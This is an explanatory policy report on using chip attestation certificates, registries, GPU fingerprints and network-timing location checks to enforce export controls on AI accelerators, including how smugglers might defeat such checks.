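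The certificates are less precise about a chip's model. AMD records the product line and silicon revision, such as "Milan-B0", so an 8-core Milan processor and a 64-core one can have the same entry. Nvidia's certificate chain includes a certificate for the GPU model, but it is unclear whether "model" means the product or the silicon design. The H100 and the H20 share a design but fall under different export rules. Unless Nvidia confirms that its certificates distinguish the two, a registry should take the product name from sales records.

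The last column shows the most serious gap. A regulator can confirm a chip it already knows about, but can't discover one that nobody declared. For AMD, even a complete list of certificates wouldn't give a reliable count of chips, because AMD generates VCEK certificates on request. A processor with ten security updates could have eleven certificates, while one that nobody has checked has none. The regulator should ask each vendor for a list of chips instead. Vendors would probably want to share it confidentially, since a public list would reveal their sales.

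A regulator could compile a partial list of Intel servers without the vendor's help by renting machines, because every TDX trust domain has access to the PPID of the server it runs on (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025, *Proof of Cloud*). The list would leave out any server the cloud provider chose not to rent out.

### What a registry entry has to hold

Proposals for AI chip registries ask for ownership records and a lifelong history of each chip, not just a list of genuine ones. To judge whether a chip is where it should be, an official would need roughly these fields:

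| Field | Who knows it | When it changes | Can a certificate from the factory hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device key and model | The chipmaker | Never | Yes |
| Owner | The seller and the buyer | At each sale | No |
| Site | The operator | At each move | No |
| Authorised use | The export authority | When it grants or amends a licence | No |
| Status, such as in service, in storage, stolen or destroyed | The owner | At any time | Only "revoked" |
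| Export paperwork | The exporter and the export authority | At each export | No |

The chipmaker could put the first buyer's name in the certificate, but the name would be wrong after the first resale. The signature covers the whole certificate, so correcting any field means issuing a new certificate and revoking the old one. Revocation is also poorly suited to recording a chip's status, because every customer's verifier would then reject a GPU that may only be in storage.

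A new certificate for every sale would also make the chipmaker vouch for facts it can't check. Nvidia knows which keys it certified, but it has to take a customer's word for where a GPU is now. And everyone who checks a chip receives its certificate, so a hospital that rents a GPU for an afternoon would see the owner's export licence number.

Facts that change are better kept in a separate signed record, indexed by the device key. When the toy accelerator with the public key (33, 3) is exported, the regulator signs entry 1, which lists its owner as firm A, its location as Singapore, and its licence as 204. When firm A moves the accelerator to Malaysia, the regulator signs entry 2 with the new site. An inspector sends the chip the nonce 4, gets back 16, and looks up (33, 3) to find where the chip should be.

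The inspector should fetch the entry from the registry, not accept a copy from the owner. Otherwise, Firm A could show entry 1 to an inspector in Singapore even after registering the move, because it still has that entry and the signature is still valid.

None of this changes the chipmaker's certificate, so a regulator could build a registry on Nvidia's existing certificates without asking Nvidia to redesign them. The regulator would, however, need Nvidia's list of keys to know whether the registry was complete.

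### Intel's ownership endorsements

Intel is working on a record of this kind for its CPUs. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner. The profile is a draft from July, but Intel has published open-source tools that create and check these statements.

The endorsement identifies the platform by its *platform instance ID* (PIID), a second number alongside the PPID. According to Intel, the PIID appears only in the certificates of servers built for several processors. The endorsement also gives the owner's name, preferably as an internet domain such as aws.amazon.com, and the dates between which the endorsement is valid. It can include a web address for fetching a newer version.

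The platform's owner or someone acting for it, not Intel, signs these endorsements. The checker has to decide in advance whose signatures to accept. The signer and the owner can be different companies, so Bronk and colleagues want the verification software to report both names.

Of the registry fields above, an endorsement records little besides the owner. It has no field for a site, an authorised use or a licence number, and under the draft, anyone who needs more fields has to define a separate format. A regulator could do this without much difficulty by copying most of the existing structure.

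The bigger problem arises when the server changes owners. The format has no way to revoke a single endorsement, so an old one stays valid until it expires. Intel's tool sets a five-year lifetime by default, though Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. If firm A signs a five-year endorsement on 2 June 2026 and quietly sells the server two months later, a checker who relies on the endorsement could keep attributing the server to firm A until June 2031.

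The draft's remedy is a factory reset at each change of ownership, which gives the platform a new PIID that no old endorsement matches. This protects a cloud provider's customers, because a server the provider no longer owns can't pass as the provider's. But it is very bad for an export regulator, because the reset also breaks the link to the server's registry entry. The regulator would have to use the processors' own registration IDs instead, which presumably survive a reset. Intel's tool can extract those too, according to *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by the moderator Benny_Intel on Intel's forum.

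### An eight-GPU server at the wrong firm

Suppose firm A buys a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and two Intel CPUs from a server maker, under a licence that names firm A as the user. A year later, inspectors find it in a data centre that belongs to firm B. Firm B cooperates, so the inspectors can check every identity in the box:

| Identity | What it proves | What sales records could add |
|---|---|---|
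| Eight GPU certificates | Eight different, genuine Nvidia GPUs answered | Which company bought each GPU from Nvidia |
| One PCK certificate | A genuine Intel platform answered | Probably nothing, because its PPID didn't exist when Intel sold the processors |
| Two processor registration certificates | Which two processors signed the platform manifest | Which company bought each processor from Intel |
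| One TPM endorsement certificate | A genuine TPM answered | Which company bought the TPM |
| A platform certificate, if the server maker issued one | The TPM belongs to this server | The server's first buyer |
| Network adapter certificates, if the adapters have them | Genuine adapters answered | Which company bought the adapters |
| The serial number on the case | Nothing on its own | The invoice to firm A |

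None of the signatures proves that the server belonged to firm A. Nvidia's own records may not prove it either, because Nvidia sells many GPUs to server makers, and in those cases its records would end with the server maker. The invoice names firm A, but it probably identifies the server by the serial number on the case, and someone could remove that label with a hair dryer and put it on another machine.

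The identities that are hardest to fake can be traced to the server maker, while the easiest one to fake can be traced to firm A. The server maker could cheaply link them by reading the eight GPU keys during final testing and storing them with the serial number. Firm A then couldn't claim that the inspectors had found somebody else's server. Without that record, an investigator can say only that Nvidia sold these GPUs to a company that also supplied firm A.

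Even with perfect sales records, nobody has a signed account of what happened after delivery. Firm A might have sold the server, lost it to a thief, or sent it to a repair company that sold it. The server could have had other owners before reaching firm B, which may have believed the sale was legal. The certificates also don't show what firm B computed with the GPUs. Investigators would have to establish these facts from witnesses, bank records and shipping documents, as in any other smuggling case.

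A registry could settle part of this if it required both parties to sign each transfer and owners to report thefts. The latest entry would still name firm A, and firm A would have to explain why it hadn't reported a sale or a theft. Without these requirements, the entry would show only that the registry was out of date.

The registry should also have an entry for each GPU, not just for the server. Suppose six of the eight GPUs are from firm A's order and the other two are from firm C's. Two companies may be selling GPUs to firm B, or two of the original GPUs may have failed and a repair company replaced them with spares that firm C had returned. An investigator can't tell which happened unless somebody recorded the repairs. With only one entry per server, the investigator wouldn't even know that the GPUs came from different orders.

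### Who already links hardware to a facility

The site is the hardest field to fill in, and some cloud customers already want it for reasons unrelated to export controls. Confidential computing doesn't protect against somebody who opens the server and attaches equipment to it, so these customers want to know that their data is in a guarded data centre. In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) use the term *Proof of Cloud* for cryptographic evidence that the machine responding to a customer is in a facility run by a known provider, and they count Intel's ownership endorsements as one version of it.

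Google's version is the easiest to use. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how a customer takes the PPID from a server's PCK certificate and looks it up in a public *confidential host registry*. If the server is one of Google's, the registry returns its zone and when Google last provisioned the server's attestation certificates. Google also puts the customer's project number, zone and virtual machine ID into the signed quote, which stops somebody from presenting a quote from another customer's machine.

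The registry lookup closes a gap described in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. Anybody could run Google's published firmware on an Intel server at home, and the resulting attestation would look exactly like one from Google's data centre. Flashbots, a blockchain research company, has added the lookup to its own verification software and notes that the check works only for Google.

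A regulator would want more than Google's sample entry provides. The entry gives the zone as "us-central1", which names a region, not a building. It also has no signature, so an inspector who saved a copy couldn't prove later that it came from Google.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of companies that mostly build blockchain services on confidential computing, wants a registry that doesn't depend on one provider. Its member zkVerify (2025) describes a public, append-only list that maps the hardware IDs of Intel and AMD servers to the facilities where those servers run. Several members check and sign each entry, so no company can change the list alone. According to iExec's *Proof of Cloud*, members visit the facility to confirm that it is a professional data centre with guards and biometric locks.

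The list started with five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb, which alliance members attested at their first joint session, during the Devconnect conference. zkVerify expected a sixth within weeks. The alliance doesn't seem to have published a later count.

Proof of Cloud's *Confidential VM Quote Processing Server* documents the software that answers queries. The software verifies a server's quote, extracts the PPID or the AMD chip ID, and checks it against lists of approved and revoked machines. If the machine is approved, the software returns a signed token with the machine's ID, a label and the time. A machine on both lists counts as revoked.

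Two details would matter to anyone who copied this design. The software can require signatures from several members, but this is optional, and in the simplest setup one server signs alone. Both lists are compiled into the software, so a server running last month's version will keep approving a machine that members revoked yesterday.

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues tested a different approach, *Data Center Execution Assurance*, on Google's cloud. It combines Intel's attestation with a quote from a TPM whose certificate the cloud provider issued, and checks that the two describe the same start-up. A checker therefore doesn't need to look the server up in a list. But Rezabek and colleagues assume that a provider wouldn't attack its own servers, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. That assumption is reasonable for a bank choosing a cloud, but not for a regulator who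 suspects the provider of selling GPUs.

| Scheme | What it records | Who vouches | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's host registry | The region and the last provisioning date | Google | Google's TDX servers, number not published |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | The owner's name and validity dates | The owner or its delegate | Draft, with tools available |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | The facility | Several alliance members | Five machines in December 2025 |
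| Data Center Execution Assurance | Nothing permanent | The cloud provider, through the TPM's certificate | Prototype |

All of these identify servers by their CPUs or TPMs rather than their GPUs. The same structure would work with GPU keys, but nobody listed in the table has built that yet.

Endorsements also describe where a machine was when somebody last checked. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest data-centre operator could remove an endorsed machine, which would keep producing valid proofs from its new location until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory. Cloud customers can treat this as unlikely because they chose the company, but it is the kind of diversion that concerns an export regulator.

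The alliance's visits are still the most promising part for a treaty, because inspectors from several countries could see each machine together and then sign its entry. But they couldn't see every machine, because the Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia had sold by October 2025 would fill about a million servers at eight GPUs per server. Inspecting them all would take more than 200,000 sessions like the alliance's first one.

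But inspectors who start from a complete list can check a sample. If 1% of the servers on the list have gone missing and inspectors visit 300 at random, the chance that they find at least one gap is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This holds however long the list is. The inspectors have to choose the servers themselves and give the operator too little notice to move GPUs between sites. They also need the vendor's list of chips to build the registry, because a random sample of declared servers will never include a server the owner left out.

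## Whether a valid signature proves which chip answered

An inspector who arrives at a randomly chosen server still has to confirm that the accelerators inside are the ones on the list. Sending a nonce and checking the signature confirms this only if nothing except the listed chip could have signed, which is the third premise behind reusing the existing certificate chains. A valid signature proves only that the responder had access to the private key. The responder could be the chip, a computer with a copy of the key, or a computer with a network connection to the chip.

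### Copied keys and forwarded questions

Suppose firm A has registered the toy accelerator, whose private key is 7 and public key is (33, 3), in Singapore, but has secretly shipped it to Shenzhen. A regulator's server sends the nonce 4 to Singapore. If firm A extracted the private key before shipping the chip, a laptop in Singapore can compute the answer, 16. If firm A has no copy of the key, the laptop can forward the nonce to Shenzhen, where the real chip computes 16 and sends it back. The regulator receives the same number and the same certificates in both cases, so it can't tell from them whether the chip or the laptop computed the answer.

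The two tricks need different defences:

| Defence | Against a copied key | Against a forwarded question |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits that resist key extraction | Helps | No effect |
| Revoking the certificate | Helps once the issuer learns of the theft | Works only by disowning a genuine chip |
| A firmware update that changes the key | Helps if the thief can't compute the new key | No effect |
| Timing the answer | No effect, because the laptop is where the chip should be | Helps |
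| Cutting the machine off from all networks during a visit | No effect | Helps |
| Recognising the chip by its physical quirks | Helps | No effect without timing or a cut connection |

An attacker can forward a GPU's attestation without extracting its key. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) forged an Intel server's attestation, then presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Their workload ran without protection. Intel's combined check of a CPU and a GPU does not rule out the same substitution.

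Adding more cryptography doesn't easily solve the problem. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of attested TLS, a protocol that adds attestation to the encryption used for web connections. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, the researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection. All seven still let a client verify a legitimate server while sending its data to a malicious one. An inspector on site can more simply unplug the network cable, but must also be sure that the machine has no hidden radio link.

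### Who holds the chip

Vendors of confidential computing assume that the party running the chip may be dishonest, but they defend against only some of the attacks that party could attempt. For Nvidia GPUs, Gu and colleagues describe an attacker who controls the host's software, can install different GPU firmware and can remove the GPU from the server. The design is not meant to protect against an attacker who opens the chip package.

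Each vendor has a version of this exclusion:

- **Intel.** Intel describes its server memory encryption as giving "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities", and points out that it published this limit in 2021.
- **AMD.** AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) puts it more briefly: "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP".
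- **Nvidia.** Tee and Happel cite an Nvidia white paper for the statement that its confidential computing isn't designed to resist advanced physical attacks. Gu and colleagues list as out of scope "sophisticated physical attacks, such as decapsulation to probe internal interconnects".

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* claims that the GPU's signing key is "never exposed to software, firmware, or the host system". That claim doesn't cover direct attacks on the silicon.

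A hospital can accept these exclusions because it chooses its cloud provider, but an export regulator can't choose who holds a diverted chip. According to *5G CATS*, police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, on 1 October 2026, on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore. A business of that size could afford laboratory work and would have sole access to the hardware for as long as it liked.

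Intel suggests that owners show which platform certificates they hold, so that customers can judge how well the machines are physically protected. Like the blockchain companies' list of machines in guarded data centres, this would not help a regulator much if the suspect owns the data centre.

### Keys taken from Intel and AMD servers

Researchers with physical access have repeatedly defeated the protections on server CPUs:

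- A team led by Robert Buhren ran its own code on AMD's security processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Another AMD Zen 'Secure Encrypted Virtualization' Vulnerability Demonstrated by Researchers*.
- WireTap and Battering RAM, by separate teams in 2025, put the SGX attestation keys of third-generation Intel Xeon servers at risk.
- TEE.fail, published in October 2025, extracted an Intel provisioning certification key (PCK) from a server whose status was fully up to date, and extracted a signing key from software inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 EPYC.
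- DDRop, published in September 2026, allowed forged attestations on Intel TDX and had a more limited effect on AMD, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

TEE.fail describes the theft of an Intel key that would let someone impersonate a processor in a registry, because that key, the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), identifies the platform. The key stolen in the paper's AMD attack wouldn't allow this, since it belonged to a customer's program rather than to the chip.

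Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected, and says the research doesn't change Intel's position on physical attacks. AMD plans no mitigations, the same answer it gave researchers from KU Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Both companies again replied to DDRop that physical attacks fall outside their threat models.

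The vendors have fixed very little. Newer Xeons have an integrity mode that Intel says gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode can't update the memory encryption of current CPUs. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for having organisations vouch for their own servers, describes waiting for new hardware as unrealistic.

The TEE.fail researchers set up a bot that produced fake attestations with one leaked key. Intel updated its revocation lists in November 2025 so that these attestations would fail, but the checking tool that came with the bot still accepted them because it used an old copy of the list.

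A more worrying result for AMD didn't need physical access at all. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed from which an EPYC Milan processor derives its chip key (VCEK), using only software. AMD's design is supposed to contain the damage from stolen keys by hashing the seed more times for older firmware than for newer firmware. Suppose there are only versions 0 to 3, the seed is 5, and the toy hash squares a number and takes the remainder after dividing by 19:

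| Firmware version | Secret |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 17 |
| 0 | 4 |

A thief who gets the 17 can compute the 4 but, with a real hash function, can't work back to the 6. A thief who gets the 5, which represents the chip's seed, can compute all the other values. Requiring a minimum firmware version is normally good protection against an old stolen key, but it doesn't protect against someone who has a Milan chip's seed.

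AMD acknowledged the first part of the attack and issued a security brief. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the technology, says that the initial weakness has been patched. But a patch can't secure a seed that has already been copied, and an owner who wants the seed can delay installing the patch.

AMD sometimes fixes flaws that its threat model excludes. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes one that requires physical access, which AMD fixed in four EPYC series. AMD released the main fixes in November and December 2025, before Shen and Qin first contacted it about Milan, so this flaw may be separate from the one they raised, even though Shen reported it too. The Milan fix leaves the boot loader's version number unchanged, so a verifier who checked only that number couldn't tell whether the owner had installed the fix.

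### Nvidia's device keys

Nobody appears to have publicly extracted a device key from a Hopper or Blackwell GPU. The TEE.fail attack extracted an Intel key, so it broke the link between the CPU and the GPU, not the GPU's own identity. News coverage can give a different impression. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that TEE.fail yields attestation keys that attackers can use to compromise Nvidia's confidential computing, and quotes the researchers as saying that they break GPU attestation.

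The CPU attacks also don't transfer directly to Nvidia's H100, because they targeted traffic to separate memory modules, and the H100's memory is inside the chip package. Nvidia acknowledged the TEE.fail findings and was preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

The nearest public result is on an older Nvidia chip. A researcher known as Kate used physical access to change supposedly locked fuses on the CMP 170HX, a mining card built on the same Ampere die as the A100, and re-enabled memory and computing units that Nvidia had switched off. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* doesn't report that she read any key, which is a different task from changing a fuse. Hopper's protections may also be better than Ampere's.

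Still, one person did this, not a state laboratory, and she says OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra designed part of her equipment. Nvidia can do little about cards already sold, because the flaw is in the silicon.

The lack of a published key extraction from a Hopper GPU is only moderately reassuring, because a smuggler who found an attack, unlike an academic, would keep it secret. For a treaty between governments with their own chip laboratories, it would be prudent to assume that somebody can copy at least a few keys.

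### Recognising a GPU by its quirks

Tee and Happel want to do without the stored key. Manufacturing makes every GPU slightly different physically, and these differences affect how it runs certain programs. If a program can measure those differences, a regulator can record them before a chip is sold and check them later.

The program makes the GPU's processing units, called *streaming multiprocessors*, race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from one GPU to another, and the program saves that order as the GPU's fingerprint. A random number, the *seed*, determines which part of each unit is used and how long it waits. The regulator sends a new seed each time, so an owner can't replay an old answer.

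To identify a GPU, the regulator compares its fingerprint with the recorded ones. If the new fingerprint is (3, 1, 4) and the records contain (3, 2, 4) for GPU A and (5, 1, 2) for GPU B, the differences add up to 1 for A and 4 for B, so the best match is A.

Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s and ran the program 20 times on each, 10 times for each of two seeds, which gave 480 fingerprints. They used eight of every ten as records and two as tests. They identified the right GPU from a single test run 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100% (98.5% to 100%).

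These are good results for a prototype, but they don't establish that the method is accurate enough for a national registry. The paired runs are still consistent with an error rate of 1.5%, which would produce 15,000 wrong answers each time a regulator checked a million GPUs. The intervals also match a calculation that treats every run as independent, although all the runs come from the same 24 chips. They therefore provide little information about how different the next thousand H200s would be.

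Lookalikes are the main concern. Suppose one pair of GPUs in 10,000 had fingerprints too similar to tell apart. There are only 276 pairs among 24 GPUs, so the test would have about a 97% chance of containing no such pair. But an owner with 10,000 GPUs who wanted a stand-in for one that had been sold would find at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.9999⁹⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 63%

The stand-in would have to match on seeds that the owner couldn't predict, which makes this harder, but nobody has measured how much harder.

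Registration takes time too, because every check uses up a seed and each run takes about 2.9 seconds. Daily checks for five years would need 1,825 seeds, and recording each one eight times would occupy a GPU for about 12 hours before sale. Monthly checks would need only 23 minutes of recording. Unlike a list of public keys, the recordings would also have to stay secret, because anyone who stole them could answer checks in place of any GPU in the registry.

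Tee and Happel acknowledge they haven't shown that fingerprints survive transport, restarts or temperature changes. They also can't rule out that someone could simulate a chip well enough to fake its answer, or speed up the program and use the time saved to hide a greater distance. A real chip in Shenzhen can run the program as well as one in Singapore, so fingerprints stop someone from using a copied key but not from forwarding the question to a chip elsewhere.

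There is even less evidence that other GPU fingerprints can identify individual chips. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) found very stable fingerprints on two Blackwell GPUs, but they were different products, so the test couldn't show whether the method distinguishes two GPUs of the same model. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses rounding differences in arithmetic to recognise a class of GPU rather than an individual chip.

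The H200 experiment is nonetheless encouraging for chips already in use. The program ran on unmodified, rented GPUs, so inspectors could in principle record Hopper GPUs during a visit, including ones for which Nvidia documents no attestation in ordinary operation. They would have to establish each chip's identity by other means on that first visit.

### What one stolen key costs a registry

*πCreds* (2026), a proposal for privacy-preserving credentials, concludes that extracting an attestation key "completely invalidates attestation guarantees". That is true for a service that accepts any genuine chip, because a thief can use one key to impersonate as many machines as it likes. A registry that expects a particular key for each entry loses much less:

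| Stolen secret | What the thief can impersonate | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia attestation key | One GPU | Until the regulator requires newer firmware |
| Nvidia device identity key | One GPU | The life of the GPU |
| Intel PCK | One platform, sometimes with several processors | Until the regulator requires a newer TCB level |
| AMD VCEK | One CPU | Until the regulator requires a newer TCB version |
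| AMD root seed | One CPU, at any firmware version | The life of the CPU |
| AMD VLEK | Any of a provider's CPUs in one product line | Until the regulator requires a newer TCB version |

A firmware update helps only if the owner can't repeat the extraction afterwards. On the Intel servers that TEE.fail affects, the owner probably can.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 registered GPUs and secretly sells 200. If it has extracted one key, it can answer for one of the missing GPUs. If it used that key for all 200, their answers would share a public key, which the registry would detect immediately. To hide the whole sale, the operator has to extract 200 keys without damaging the GPUs it wants to sell. Gu and colleagues describe opening the package as likely to destroy the silicon. If half the attempts destroyed the GPU, the operator would lose about 200 GPUs in order to sell 200, and a regulator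 who asked to see the destroyed GPUs would probably become suspicious.

Looking for duplicates works less well when the operator has extracted a key for every missing GPU. A duplicate appears only if the copy and the original both answer, and the new owner of a smuggled GPU doesn't have to let it answer. Nvidia might see the same key in two countries if the new owner used its attestation service, but the owner can avoid that service. Finding no duplicates is therefore poor evidence that nobody has copied a key. Inspectors who did find one would know that something was wrong but not which machine had the original GPU, so they would have to visit both.

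The cost of extraction matters more than whether it is possible. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the equipment for this kind of CPU attack at around $170,000, while theirs cost less than $1,000. If somebody found a similarly cheap method for Hopper that left the GPU working, an operator could repeat it on every chip it wanted to sell. KU Leuven (2025) reports that its Battering RAM attack leaves no trace on the server, so inspectors might not be able to tell afterwards which keys were safe.

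A regulator can make copied keys less useful by testing each GPU's performance as well as its signature. A laptop with a copied key can sign a nonce, but it can't compute as fast as an H100. If inspectors cut a site's outside connections and gave every registered GPU a demanding computation at the same time, the operator would need a comparable GPU for each one it had sold. Class fingerprints could make it harder to substitute a different model. The operator could still swap one H100 for another, but would gain little unless the regulator didn't know about the replacements.

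## Using device identities to locate exported chips

Every check so far depends on the owner connecting the chip and passing requests on to it, which is the fourth premise behind reusing the existing certificate chains. This premise is weakest for location checks, which the United States may soon require for exported AI chips, because the owners who are most important to check are the ones who would rather not respond.

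### From a delay to a distance

No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers quickly must be close. To make use of this, a regulator sets up a server, called a *landmark*, at a known place. The landmark sends the chip a nonce, the chip signs it, and the landmark records the time *t* until the answer arrives. That gives an upper limit on the distance *d* to the chip:

*d* ≤ *v* · (*t* − processing time) / 2

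Here *v* is the speed of the signal, and the division by 2 accounts for the return trip. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses 200,000 km per second for optical fibre, about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If the signal spends 10 milliseconds (ms) travelling there and back, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,000 km away.

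Suppose firm A has registered the toy accelerator in Singapore. A landmark there sends the nonce 4 and gets back 16 after 10 ms of travel. The accelerator can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km from Singapore. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 ms. Even if firm A had a radio link carrying signals at 300,000 km per second, the chip would have to be within 1,500 km of the landmark to answer in 10 ms.

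A slow answer proves much less than a fast one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* points out that a dishonest owner can add delay but can't remove travel time. An answer that takes 60 ms shows only that the chip is within 6,000 km, so it could be in Singapore or Shenzhen. Answers can also be slow when the owner is honest, because internet traffic seldom takes the direct route. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York, 7,500 km apart, that travels 11,050 km through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki.

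Each millisecond of error in the processing time moves the limit by 100 km. If the regulator subtracts 5 ms for signing and the owner finds a way to sign in 2 ms, the calculated limit will be 300 km too small. A cautious regulator would subtract only the shortest time in which the chip could sign.

Locating chips is harder near borders. Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao in China, so a landmark in Seoul would need a reply within 6 ms to rule out Qingdao if signals travel at fibre speed, or within 4 ms if they travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. IAPS applied the vacuum speed to real network delays and thinks that chips could fail the test more than half the time even when they are where their owners say they are.

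### What the device key adds

The signature shows that the answer came from the registered chip or from someone with a copy of its key. Without it, firm A could leave any computer in Singapore to answer the landmark. If the owner forwards the nonce to the chip in Shenzhen, the signed answer arrives too late.

The landmark has to time the GPU's signed answer. If it timed an ordinary ping and collected the signature separately, a computer in Singapore could answer the ping while the GPU sent its signature from somewhere else. Avellar and Grunewald add that an attacker who took over a landmark could falsify its measurements, so a regulator should compare measurements from several landmarks under separate control.

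GPS signals don't reliably reach chips inside data centres, and IAPS cites a GPS spoofing attack that cost about $200. A chip's signature on a GPS position would prove only that the chip had received those coordinates.

### How accurate it is

Researchers have already timed signed responses from Nvidia's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration used servers from Google's ordinary cloud service as landmarks, so a regulator might not need to build its own landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald call the H100 prototype "rudimentary". The prototype shows that the parts work together when the owner cooperates, but catching an owner who cheats is much harder. Nvidia also documents H100 attestation only for confidential computing, so a regulator couldn't assume that every H100 can produce signed responses during normal use.

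The published accuracy figures vary widely:

- Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays a figure of about 20 miles (32 km) at best from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).
- Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports location checks, gives a median of about 60 miles (97 km).
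- The topology study placed a B200 within 79 km where landmarks were dense, and an older V100 within 298 km where they were sparse. It recognised the GPUs by physical fingerprints, not device keys.
- IAPS gives a range of roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method and the landmarks.

Some methods estimate a chip's distance more precisely by assuming typical internet delays. An owner can make the chip appear closer than it is by renting *dark fibre*, an unused cable that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. The upper limit from the formula is less precise, but no cable can make it too low if the regulator uses the speed of light in a vacuum. For export control, that reliability is usually more useful than a precise estimate that a smuggler can shift.

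Any of these figures would be enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but none would reliably separate two data centres in the same city. Locating a chip also doesn't identify who is using it, which matters when a Chinese company rents GPUs in Malaysia over the internet.

CSET compared location methods in a September 2026 report. In its summary, CSET names pings and physical inspections as the two best methods, finds pings more cost-effective, and recommends a ping system with a small number of inspections. This combination is sensible because inspectors can look for copied keys and missing chips at sites where the pings raise no suspicion.

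Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is about $1 to $5 per GPU per year for the landmarks, if spread over the 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia had sold by October 2025. Transformer's figure comes from the same IAPS paper, so it isn't independent evidence. Even if the estimate were ten times too low, the cost would be trivial next to the price of a GPU.

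### How Fleet Intelligence works

Of the tools data centres already use, Nvidia's free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, comes closest to a location check. Its software agent runs on the operator's servers and sends Nvidia a daily signed report from each Blackwell or newer GPU. The report shows that the GPU is genuine but not where it is. The operator indicates location by enrolling its servers in *compute zones*, which Nvidia describes as groups of machines at the same physical or cloud location.

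The compute zone is presumably whatever the operator entered at enrolment, so on its own it is only the operator's claim, which timing measurements could test. In December 2025 an Nvidia official said that the software would approximate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia-run servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia planned to start with Blackwell and was looking into support for Hopper and Ampere.

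Nvidia's two blog posts about the service describe the monitoring and attestation but not the timing. They leave open whether Nvidia times the same message that the GPU signs. If the two messages are separate, an owner could answer the timing messages from Singapore while GPUs in Shenzhen passed their daily attestation. Nvidia could settle the question by publishing the protocol.

Operators see the location data first, on their dashboard. Nvidia doesn't automatically receive it from every customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Since Nvidia hosts the dashboard, that limit probably depends more on its terms of service than on any technical barrier.

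Nvidia also can't use the service to switch off a GPU, it says. When it announced the software, Nvidia wrote that the agent only reads data and can't modify a GPU's configuration or operation, and that Nvidia GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". So if Fleet Intelligence showed a GPU in a forbidden country, Nvidia could report it, but the GPU would keep working.

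### From an option to a condition of sale

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as optional software, but has since made it compulsory for some customers.

The first group was in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that cloud providers there now have to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. A provider that refuses would miss out on the public endorsement and preferred access to Nvidia's chips that come with the status. Nvidia hadn't clarified whether existing partners would have to enrol too.

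On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require all *neoclouds* outside the United States to use the software. A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out GPUs. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that its products are still there. The announcement came three days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions in the Senate about the company's compliance with export controls.

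Martin also spoke to Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server supplier with a base in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried about delays for honest customers but said his company would adopt the tool if that helped it get approval for GPUs. Buyers will probably accept monitoring as long as they want more chips.

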